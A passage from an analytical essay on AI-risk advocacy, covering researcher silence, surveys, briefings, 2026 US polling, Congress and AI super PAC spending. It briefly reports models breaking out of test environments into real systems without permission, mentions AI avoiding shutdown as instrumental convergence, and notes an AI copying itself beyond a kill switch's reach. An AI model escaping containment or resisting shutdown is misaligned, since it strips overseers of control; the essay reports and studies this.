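| Episode | Timing | Likely course without the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind gets its first investors, 2010 | Early | Google and Facebook build strong AI teams a few years later |
| OpenAI founded, 2015 | Early, though large companies were already investing | Large language models arrive later, perhaps by a few years |
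| Anthropic founded, 2021 | In between, after large language models but before ChatGPT | Its founders go on building AI elsewhere |
| xAI founded, 2023 | Late | Musk may well start a company anyway, for other reasons |
| *Situational Awareness*, 2024 | Late | The United States still competes with China, perhaps with less urgency |

The clearest cases of alarm creating a new competitor came early, although people who worry about races usually fear alarm raised late the most. In 2010 and 2015 very few groups were trying to build AGI, so one more well-funded team made a large difference. Today the frontier companies are already racing, and hearing again that their products are powerful is unlikely to make them go much faster.

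Governments have more room to speed up. They could put military budgets behind AI and move the work into secret laboratories, where outside researchers could not check it. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* warns safety groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, that if they convinced Washington that AI was the key to humanity's future, the government would pursue it for military purposes rather than respond as they hope.

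Silence would do little to prevent that now. The 2017 post's argument depended on most people finding AGI laughable, and few officials still do. They hear about AI's power from the companies that sell it and from colleagues who see AI as a contest with China. If safety groups stopped talking, officials would still hear about AI's power but much less about its danger.

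## How awareness of AI risk spreads among researchers and institutions

One reason to keep quiet about AI risk is fear of starting a race. A more ordinary reason is fear of looking foolish or annoying an employer. If many worried people stay silent for this second reason, each hears little worry from the others and may conclude that hardly anyone else is worried.

A researcher or official who never mentions AI risk may not know the argument, may have rejected it, or may accept it in private. Briefings help people who don't know the argument, but do little for someone who has considered it and disagrees, or who agrees but expects to be penalized for saying so. People who say lack of awareness is the main constraint therefore need to show that most of those who stay silent don't know the argument.

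### How a common belief can stay hidden

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misstating one's views because of social pressure. He used the idea to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe looked secure until they fell in 1989. Many citizens opposed them in private, but each saw neighbours who appeared loyal. Once some people protested openly, it became safer for others to join, and opposition that had existed for years seemed sudden.

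A simplified version of the account needs only two quantities. Hiding a view costs a person b in discomfort, and being the only one to voice it costs c. The cost of speaking falls steadily to zero as more colleagues speak, so the person speaks once:

c × (1 − share of colleagues already speaking) < b

With a b of 3 and a c of 4, the person waits until more than a quarter of colleagues have spoken. A junior researcher whose visa depends on the job might be just as afraid of AI but have a c of 30, and would wait until more than 90% had spoken.

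In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that a small change in one person's willingness to join a crowd can change what the whole crowd does. Suppose 100 people are standing in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 throws a stone, which is enough for the person with threshold 1, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would follow the first, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two rioters. Granovetter pointed out that a newspaper would describe a radical mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although the crowds are almost identical.

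Knowing the average threshold is not enough to predict the outcome. Suppose the thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About four of the 100 people end up acting if the standard deviation is 12, but nearly all do if it is 13.

If researchers behave like this, their silence is weak evidence that they are not worried, and one resignation could set off hundreds of public warnings. But those warnings would not prove that the fear had been common all along, because once most colleagues are voicing alarm, social pressure may lead doubters to sign a statement they don't believe or keep their doubts to themselves.

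### The stigma in machine learning

In 2022, some months before ChatGPT, a discussion on LessWrong tried to explain why machine-learning researchers so rarely talked about AGI. A writer who had worked at MIRI argued that plenty of good introductions to the risk existed and that informed disagreement was not the main obstacle. In the writer's view, researchers who became worried seldom told their colleagues, for several reasons:

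- AGI sounded like science fiction. The field had gone through "AI winters", when funding collapsed after researchers promised too much, and serious people had learned to avoid grand predictions.
- Colleagues might take the subject as an attack on their field.
- Scientists had little practice in forecasting technology or in holding back research because of its effects on society.

A former researcher at a large technology company's AI laboratory said that raising AGI safety there was a faux pas, even over lunch. Colleagues found it distracting, thought it rude because it implied that their work was harmful, and took it as a sign that the speaker belonged to an unpopular crowd. The researcher thought that good arguments achieve little because most engineers decide which moral problems are theirs by watching what their community rewards. Fairness had become a recognised responsibility in machine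 learning partly through such rewards.

The MIRI writer also described researchers as torn between presenting AI as important, which it was, and sounding sober. They could do both by arguing over the word "AGI", promising that AI would cure cancer without explaining how, or placing the big effects in an indefinite future.

Some participants plainly disagreed. One found the arguments weak and suspected that effective altruists accepted them mainly because the discussion attracted people who were already convinced. Another had read most of the recommended introductions and found many of them old, long or full of gaps. Neither was silent out of embarrassment, and more polite conversation would not have persuaded them.

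The MIRI writer's remedy was to be blunt. As evidence, the writer noted that a 2014 newspaper article by Stephen Hawking and others had almost no effect, while a tweet by Elon Musk that year had a large one. A reader replied that Musk had been reacting to *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Without a respectable academic book behind it, the tweet might have been easy to dismiss.

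### Public warnings and joint statements

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, both began to warn the public about AI in 2023. Hinton left Google that May, saying he wanted to talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company. Bengio put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20% that year, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Neither was risking his career by speaking, since Hinton was 75 and Bengio was an eminent professor, and their fame made it harder to dismiss other worried researchers as cranks.

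Hinton and Bengio had both changed their views, not just become more willing to state them. Hinton said he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Bengio had known the arguments for years but took them much more seriously after ChatGPT. ChatGPT's release could have changed many researchers' private opinions at once, so they might have begun to speak out in 2023 even without seeing others do so.

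At the end of that month, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people had signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Because the signatures appeared together, nobody had to be the first to speak out. The statement also proposed no policy, so signing it didn't commit anyone to giving something up.

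A researcher's threshold for signing can differ from one statement to the next. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, but the heads of the three companies did not. These executives plainly knew the argument, so a briefing would not have changed their minds. They either disagreed with the ban or were unwilling to accept its consequences.

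By 2026 it had become much easier for employees to speak out. In July, 1,386 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. More than 1,200 of them, including senior executives, had signed by the day after it appeared (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories warned that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control AI, and said that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They asked only for the option of slowing down, which probably helped to attract so many signatures.

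On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a post that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but choose their words in the press to sound sensible. The post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), drew 24 million views within two days. Coxon also said that the industry had not absorbed the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence (Chivers, *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026).

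Other researchers soon gave similar warnings. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

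One resignation appears to have made others willing to speak, as in Granovetter's crowd, but Christiano and Nanda work on AI safety and had already discussed the danger publicly for years. Warnings from people with no public record of concern, especially the executives Coxon described, would be better evidence of hidden belief.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (May 2026) proposes that researchers at seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, pledge to walk out only if the number of pledges reaches a threshold. An indicator would show when the total was getting close so that they could make plans. Nobody would have to resign alone, but Chinese researchers might be less able to join, and Western researchers might not take part without them. A count that stalled at a few percent could also do harm by convincing worried employees that they were a small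 minority.

The taboo may now apply less to believing that AI could cause extinction than to calling for drastic action. An AI researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% without seeming eccentric, but few who do so call for spending or restrictions on the scale that such a figure would justify. Each may assume that the others have good reasons not to. Or they may see no measure that would work, in which case the obstacle is the lack of a convincing plan rather than a fear of speaking out.

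### What researchers report in surveys

Surveys can reduce social pressure because respondents don't have to answer in front of their colleagues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. So the worry was common among researchers well before more than a thousand employees signed a statement.

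*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey, gives a different impression. The team emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 replies. Asked what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% of respondents named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%) were each named more often than either. About 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

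Both results can be right, because a researcher may see a 10% chance of extinction at some point and still worry most about fraud next year. Grace and colleagues asked how likely a disaster was. O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents to name a single worry in their own words, which comes closer to measuring salience.

The two teams disagree about which question is better. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they could foresee the future, and that the group behind the 2023 survey specialises in existential risk. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, everyone who completed that survey answered two of four versions of a question about outcomes similar to extinction, and the median answer was about 5% on three versions and 10% on the other. The similar medians make it unlikely that odd wording in one version produced the result, but they don't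 show that the estimates are accurate.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology. But their survey is a poor guide to opinion inside frontier companies in 2026, because the final sample is only 4.3% of the people they invited, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and the answers are more than two years old. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. But someone could want that because of unemployment or cybercrime, without fearing extinction.

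Some researchers know the technology well and still reject a premise of the argument for AI risk. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of a leading AI association, in which 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Recent progress may have changed many of their minds, but their doubts at the time did not come from a lack of information.

The most direct evidence that ignorance matters comes from Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 usable replies, about two-thirds of them from academics. Of these respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet many hardly knew the ideas behind the concern:

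- 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off.
- 58% were equally unfamiliar with "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.
- 33% were equally unfamiliar with the alignment problem itself.

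People who knew AI safety concepts worried more about AI risk. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought people could always turn off an AI system that behaved badly, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

The link is weak, though. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The cause may also run the other way, since worried people have more reason to read about AI safety. And agreeing that researchers "should be concerned" is not a strong commitment. Since 43% of respondents thought people overstate the risks, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

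### How far one conversation moves people

Testing whether ignorance causes doubt requires presenting the argument to people and seeing whether they change their minds. Field tried this by giving each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings about dangers from technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this stage of the survey, or about 22 for each text. A simple comparison of two groups that small would reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 0.85 standard deviations, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect.

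A live event seems to have changed people's views more. In March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 of them estimated the risk both before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

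| How much people had heard or read before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The median makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next, although 61% of the audience did not change their answer. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

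This was an unusual audience. People had chosen to attend a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate beforehand was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. For the Harvard question, they also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their answers. Some of the rise after the talk may have come from politeness or excitement. There was no control group, and nobody checked whether the rise lasted. The speaker was also one of the two researchers who analysed the results.

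Newcomers to the argument changed their estimates the most, which fits the claim that awareness is missing. But another of Kestin and Soares' findings counts against that claim. Before the event, people who had heard a great deal about the argument gave estimates no higher than those who had heard little. If learning about AI risk reliably caused lasting concern, the well-read should have arrived more worried. The newcomers left with higher estimates than the experts, and further reading might bring those estimates back down. However, everybody had chosen to attend, so the newcomers may have been unusually anxious to begin with.

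Studies of deep canvassing, in which canvassers hold doorstep conversations, listen without judging and exchange personal stories, had control groups and follow-up, which the Harvard event lacked. In field experiments published in 2020, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found that these conversations shifted attitudes towards immigrants and transgender people by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The shifts lasted for months. In one of the experiments, conversations that used only arguments had no detectable effect.

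Prejudice is probably harder to shift than opinions about AI, which many people formed only recently. Even so, the result suggests that a 30-minute meeting is unlikely to transform a busy official's views. If the effects added up, it would take a dozen such conversations to move someone by one standard deviation. CeSIA's director similarly argues for repeated contact from several independent groups. He may well be right, but repeated contact makes persuasion expensive, and the cost of persuasion per person determined the best use of money in the worked example of supervision and adoption.

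### Lawmakers and international bodies

ControlAI has applied the awareness theory to politicians. Between late 2024 and May 2025, one of its staff briefed more than 70 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies on the threat from AI. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Its only campaigner in Canada had similar success.

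These results suggest that some politicians had not considered the subject and had no settled objection, but they don't show how a typical politician would react. Politicians who accept a meeting are probably more open than those who refuse, and nobody has compared them with a similar group that received no briefing. Backing a campaign is also much easier than voting against one's party.

In the United States, 40 sitting members of Congress, about 7% of the total, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. CeSIA's director estimates that the number doubles roughly every 5.5 months, but going from five members to 40 in about 40 months takes only three doublings, or one every 13 months or so. The faster rate could apply only to a recent burst. The count includes members whatever their views, so one who mentions AGI to urge victory over China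 counts the same as one who wants a treaty. Most of the 40 are near the bottom of the scale of policymaker belief described earlier.

CeSIA searched 1,534 submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance and found that under 1% mentioned existential risk. After a reader pointed out that about 7% raised something like loss of control, CeSIA read the submissions about AI pursuing its own goals and found only about ten that discussed human extinction, disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence. More than 200 submissions called for "red lines", or limits that no AI developer should cross.

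CeSIA's director interprets these figures as a sign of self-censorship. He says that almost all the think tanks whose staff discuss existential risk freely with him are vague about it in public. CeSIA itself was vague on its website and in its campaign for red lines. Even Bengio has faced this criticism. When he announced an update to the International AI Safety Report in October 2025, Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner, complained that it left out superintelligence, existential risk and loss of control.

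We can't tell from the UN count how common self-censorship is, because most of the organisations may care more about other issues. A fairer test would look only at groups whose leaders have signed a statement about extinction and count how many mention extinction in their submissions. The vague joint submission that CeSIA refused to sign would clearly fail this test.

Officials in these institutions may also know little about AI risk, since they hear mostly from companies. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, counted 97 meetings about AI between senior European Commission officials and outsiders in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. CeSIA's director estimates that fewer than five of the main AI safety organisations deal with the UN, and that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums don't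 know that serious people see a big problem. He has often heard that an institution was "already covered" and then found that one person had given one talk there in 2023.

National security officials seem better informed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years, and that a sizeable minority feared losing control of AI. A briefing on whether powerful AI is coming would add little for such people. They are also the officials whose reaction worried Karnofsky most.

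### Telling missing awareness from disagreement

The possible reasons for silence predict different results if someone questions or briefs the people concerned.

| Why someone is silent | Can explain the argument? | Answer to an anonymous question | After a good briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know the argument | No | Little concern | Concern may rise |
| Knows it and disagrees | Yes | Little concern | Little change |
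| Agrees but fears the cost of speaking | Yes | Much more concern than in public | Little change |

Most existing evidence doesn't show whether people understand the case for AI risk. A respondent who has heard the phrase "instrumental convergence" may not understand the idea, while someone who has never heard it may have worked out the idea alone. In Field's survey, 51% expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, although most respondents barely knew the technical term. A better survey would ask people to explain the case for AI risk in their own words, and have the answers marked by judges who don't know the respondents' opinions. If most sceptics could explain the case well, a lack of awareness would not be the problem.

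A list experiment could measure how many people privately believe that AI could well cause human extinction. Half the respondents see four unrelated statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a fifth stating this belief. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% agree with the fifth statement, though nobody has revealed which statements they agree with. If only 10% of a similar group agreed when asked openly, about two-thirds of the believers would be hiding their view.

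The strongest evidence would come from a randomised trial. An organisation could brief a random half of a group of willing officials immediately and the other half six months later, comparing the two halves just before the second round of briefings. It would need to record both what officials thought and what they did, such as whether they raised AI risk in a meeting or supported a bill.

A trial like this would need roughly 2,450 people in each half, or 4,900 in total, to reliably detect a shift as small as 0.08 standard deviations. There are enough machine-learning researchers for that, since O'Donovan and colleagues collected almost that many replies by email. But CeSIA's director thinks the beliefs of somewhere between 100 and 1,000 people will decide how much political will there is. Even if 1,000 of them took part, the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect would be about 0.18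 standard deviations.

The trial should also include a group that hears both the warning and a capable sceptic. If people in this group are still concerned months later, lack of awareness was what had kept them from being concerned. If their concern fades, or if they can repeat the argument accurately and still reject it, advocates would do better to spend additional money on stronger evidence than on more briefings.

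## Whether public concern turns into policy

Persuading officials one meeting at a time is slow, and they might act sooner if voters demanded action. In 2026 most Americans told pollsters they worried that AI could threaten humanity, so the year is a short test of whether public concern produces policy.

### What alarmed people

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would share its new Mythos model with only a handful of organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported the company's warning that the model might enable cyberattacks if software makers could not test their defences first. Nolan (2026) reported a stir among cybersecurity experts and policymakers.

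That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed about a week apart that their models had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some of their tests while they added monitoring and other safeguards, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September reached far more people. Fortune put the overnight audience for his posts at more than 100 million. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

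Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading US companies to cooperate in slowing down. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the idea.

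### Concern became a majority view

In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". About 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

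The rise is probably smaller than these two figures suggest, because threatening human survival is a weaker claim than ending the human race. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives a better comparison over time. Concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, but concern among conservatives hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. With so little change among conservatives, concern across the whole population is unlikely to have risen by 27 points.

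Other polls asked how likely a disaster is. Landymore describes a September Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | They are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
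| Politico | September | There is at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |

The Argument's poll came before the September warnings, which may explain part of the difference. People can also worry about something they think is unlikely, as most passengers who fear flying do, so the 73% should not be read as the share of Americans who expect a catastrophe.

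People also disagree about what the danger is. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Many people fear both, since CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. But a government that wanted to satisfy the larger group in Quinnipiac's poll could concentrate on criminals and hostile states and do little about loss of control.

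Support for regulation is very broad. Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. But the only downside mentioned in the question was slower development, which falls on AI companies. Respondents weren't asked whether they would accept a smaller pension fund or a Chinese lead in AI, which opponents would bring up in a real debate.

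Support for stopping AI development depends on what other options a poll offers. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI is now advanced enough to justify a pause. Quinnipiac offered several options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it.

The size of the gap between the parties also depends on the question. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a much wider gap in a poll on 18–21 September, with 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

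Even so, most voters in both parties want regulation. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that in August, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict rules for AI. It also found that since late 2024, trust in AI to act in the public interest had fallen from 56% to 44% among Democrats and risen from 45% to 56% among Republicans. If concern about AI becomes associated with Democrats, Republican politicians will find it harder to support rules that most of their voters want.

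### Most voters put other issues first

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two.

These figures imply that only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI that high. About 7% of those who expected extinction ranked it that high, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else, and rounding could account for the difference. Believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to have had almost no effect on whether a voter made AI a priority.

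Many of these people may not have meant what they told the pollster, since somebody who really expected extinction would be unlikely to rank it below petrol prices. Or they may have thought that politicians could do nothing about it, or that it was many years away. Advocates would need to offer a workable plan to people who doubt that politicians can help, and evidence about timing to people who think the danger is far off.

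Polls taken after the September warnings give higher figures, but their questions were different. In an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults on 8–12 October, 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The figures were 85% for the economy, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran. People could choose several issues, so 35% may reflect no more concern than 6% in a poll that allowed only two.

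*The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the same three issues topped Gallup's October poll of registered voters. Polls that give people a list of issues probably overstate the salience of AI, because the list prompts respondents to think of it.

AP-NORC also asked what the next Congress should focus on. About 8 in 10 registered voters said lowering living costs should be a high priority, while about 4 in 10 said the same of new AI laws (Sanders and Catalini, 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*).

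Voters were as likely to want Congress to prioritise investigating the Trump administration as passing AI laws, but the investigations were much more likely to get onto the agenda. About 6 in 10 Democrats called them one of the highest priorities, and the Democratic leader in the House had promised extensive oversight. An issue can reach the agenda with modest overall support if one party's voters demand it and that party's leaders take it up. AI regulation has broad support, but neither party has made it a central promise.

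### What Congress did

Senators reacted quickly to the September warnings. Two days after Coxon resigned, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill the following week.

By 15 September there were three proposals. Bernie Sanders, an independent, wanted to ban superintelligence. Republican John Kennedy was about to introduce a bill requiring a "kill switch" for AI, and Republican Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected none of the three to advance. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their bill.

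The next day, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterm elections had essentially gone. On 23 September, Sanders and other lawmakers unveiled a bill to permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). By 29 September, the bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). With five weeks left before the election, it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a joint bill.

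Sanders's ban deals directly with existential risk. Kennedy's kill switch does too, in principle, but it would help only if people noticed the danger in time and the AI system had not already copied itself elsewhere.

Three weeks is too short to judge Congress, which often takes years to pass a law. But the approaching election seems to have given members a reason to wait before voting on a safety bill. If voters had cared intensely about AI, the election should have made members keener to vote, because they could have campaigned on the bill.

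President Trump's position also matters more than another few points in the polls. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that he remained opposed to regulation. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. Supporters of regulation could avoid a veto by attaching AI rules to a bill he needed, or by changing his mind. Segerie's plan to persuade the president's advisers is aimed at his opposition, which a mass campaign might not change.

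The president can also act without Congress, but the executive order that followed Mythos does not deal with loss of control, as Segerie complained.

An agreement with China would have less public support than domestic rules. Fox News (2026) found in May that 51% of registered voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while 49% wanted it to act independently. About 6 in 10 Republicans wanted independent action, and the same share of Democrats wanted coordination. The question did not mention China, and doing so would probably have lowered support for coordination. This is a problem for any proposal like Plan A, which depends on a deal between the US and Chinese governments.

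### State laws and local votes

Several American rules on catastrophic risk came before the public alarm of 2026. In 2025, California and New York passed laws that require large developers of the most capable models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The legislators who wrote them could pass them without most voters being frightened, because few voters were following the subject closely and enough colleagues were willing to resist the industry's lobbying.

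The state laws are much weaker than a ban or a licensing system, so they don't show that stronger measures could pass as quietly. A federal law could also replace them with something weaker. The largest industry-backed campaign group wants a single set of national rules that overrides state laws.

Voters had their clearest effect on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. In November they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). An earlier Quinnipiac poll, reported by EconoTimes, found that 72% of adults opposed having one in their own community. These were direct votes on specific buildings near people's homes. Existential risk is neither specific nor local, and people can't vote on it directly, so the results are weak evidence of how they would vote on it.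 Blocking local construction might slow AI development a little, but companies can build elsewhere.

### AI money in the midterms

The midterm elections set AI companies' money against both public opinion and money from other AI companies. Two networks of super PACs took part. Super PACs are US political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates.

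Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, favours light regulation. Its biggest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave money to an associated nonprofit on the condition that it not be spent on elections.

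The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this on one candidate, Alex Bores, who was running for the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th congressional district. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on AI safety. Leading the Future opposed him and Public First supported him.

Bores lost. Stan estimates that about $8.1 million was spent against Bores and $15 million for him, slightly different figures from Sledge's. By Stan's figures, Bores's side spent nearly twice as much, so the result doesn't show that industry money beat AI safety. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters in the 12th district may have decided on other issues.

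Leading the Future then became more cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline".

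Most Republicans whom either network backed also lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but it had an obvious interest in that conclusion. There are several reasons for doubt:

- The count comes from a Fortune tally that covers only the closest races, and leaves out the safe seats where Leading the Future put most of its money.
- Republicans backed by the network that wants stronger safeguards lost too. If voters had been punishing candidates for opposing AI regulation, those Republicans should have done better.
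- It was a bad year to be a Republican in a close race. EconoTimes cites polls that put Trump's approval at 32% and 36%.
- Voters who did have AI in mind may have been thinking about electricity bills or jobs. "Data Center Darline" was not a slogan about extinction.

A fair test would compare these candidates with similar Republicans who received no AI money. Suppose the networks backed 20 Republicans in close races and 13 lost. If 13 out of 20 similar candidates without AI money also lost, the spending made no difference. Even a real difference would not show why people voted as they did. Pollsters would have to ask voters which issue decided their vote and, preferably, whether they knew who had paid for the advertisements.

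The elections may still affect policy through what politicians believe about them. Leading the Future followed the example of a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024, partly to punish candidates who favoured regulation. Such groups have the most influence when politicians are too frightened to oppose them. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Leading the Future finished the elections with just over $20 million, down from about $100 million at its start. If members of Congress conclude that they can vote for AI regulation without losing their seats, political will becomes easier to build, even if they are wrong about why the Republicans lost.

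### Would a warning shot do the work?

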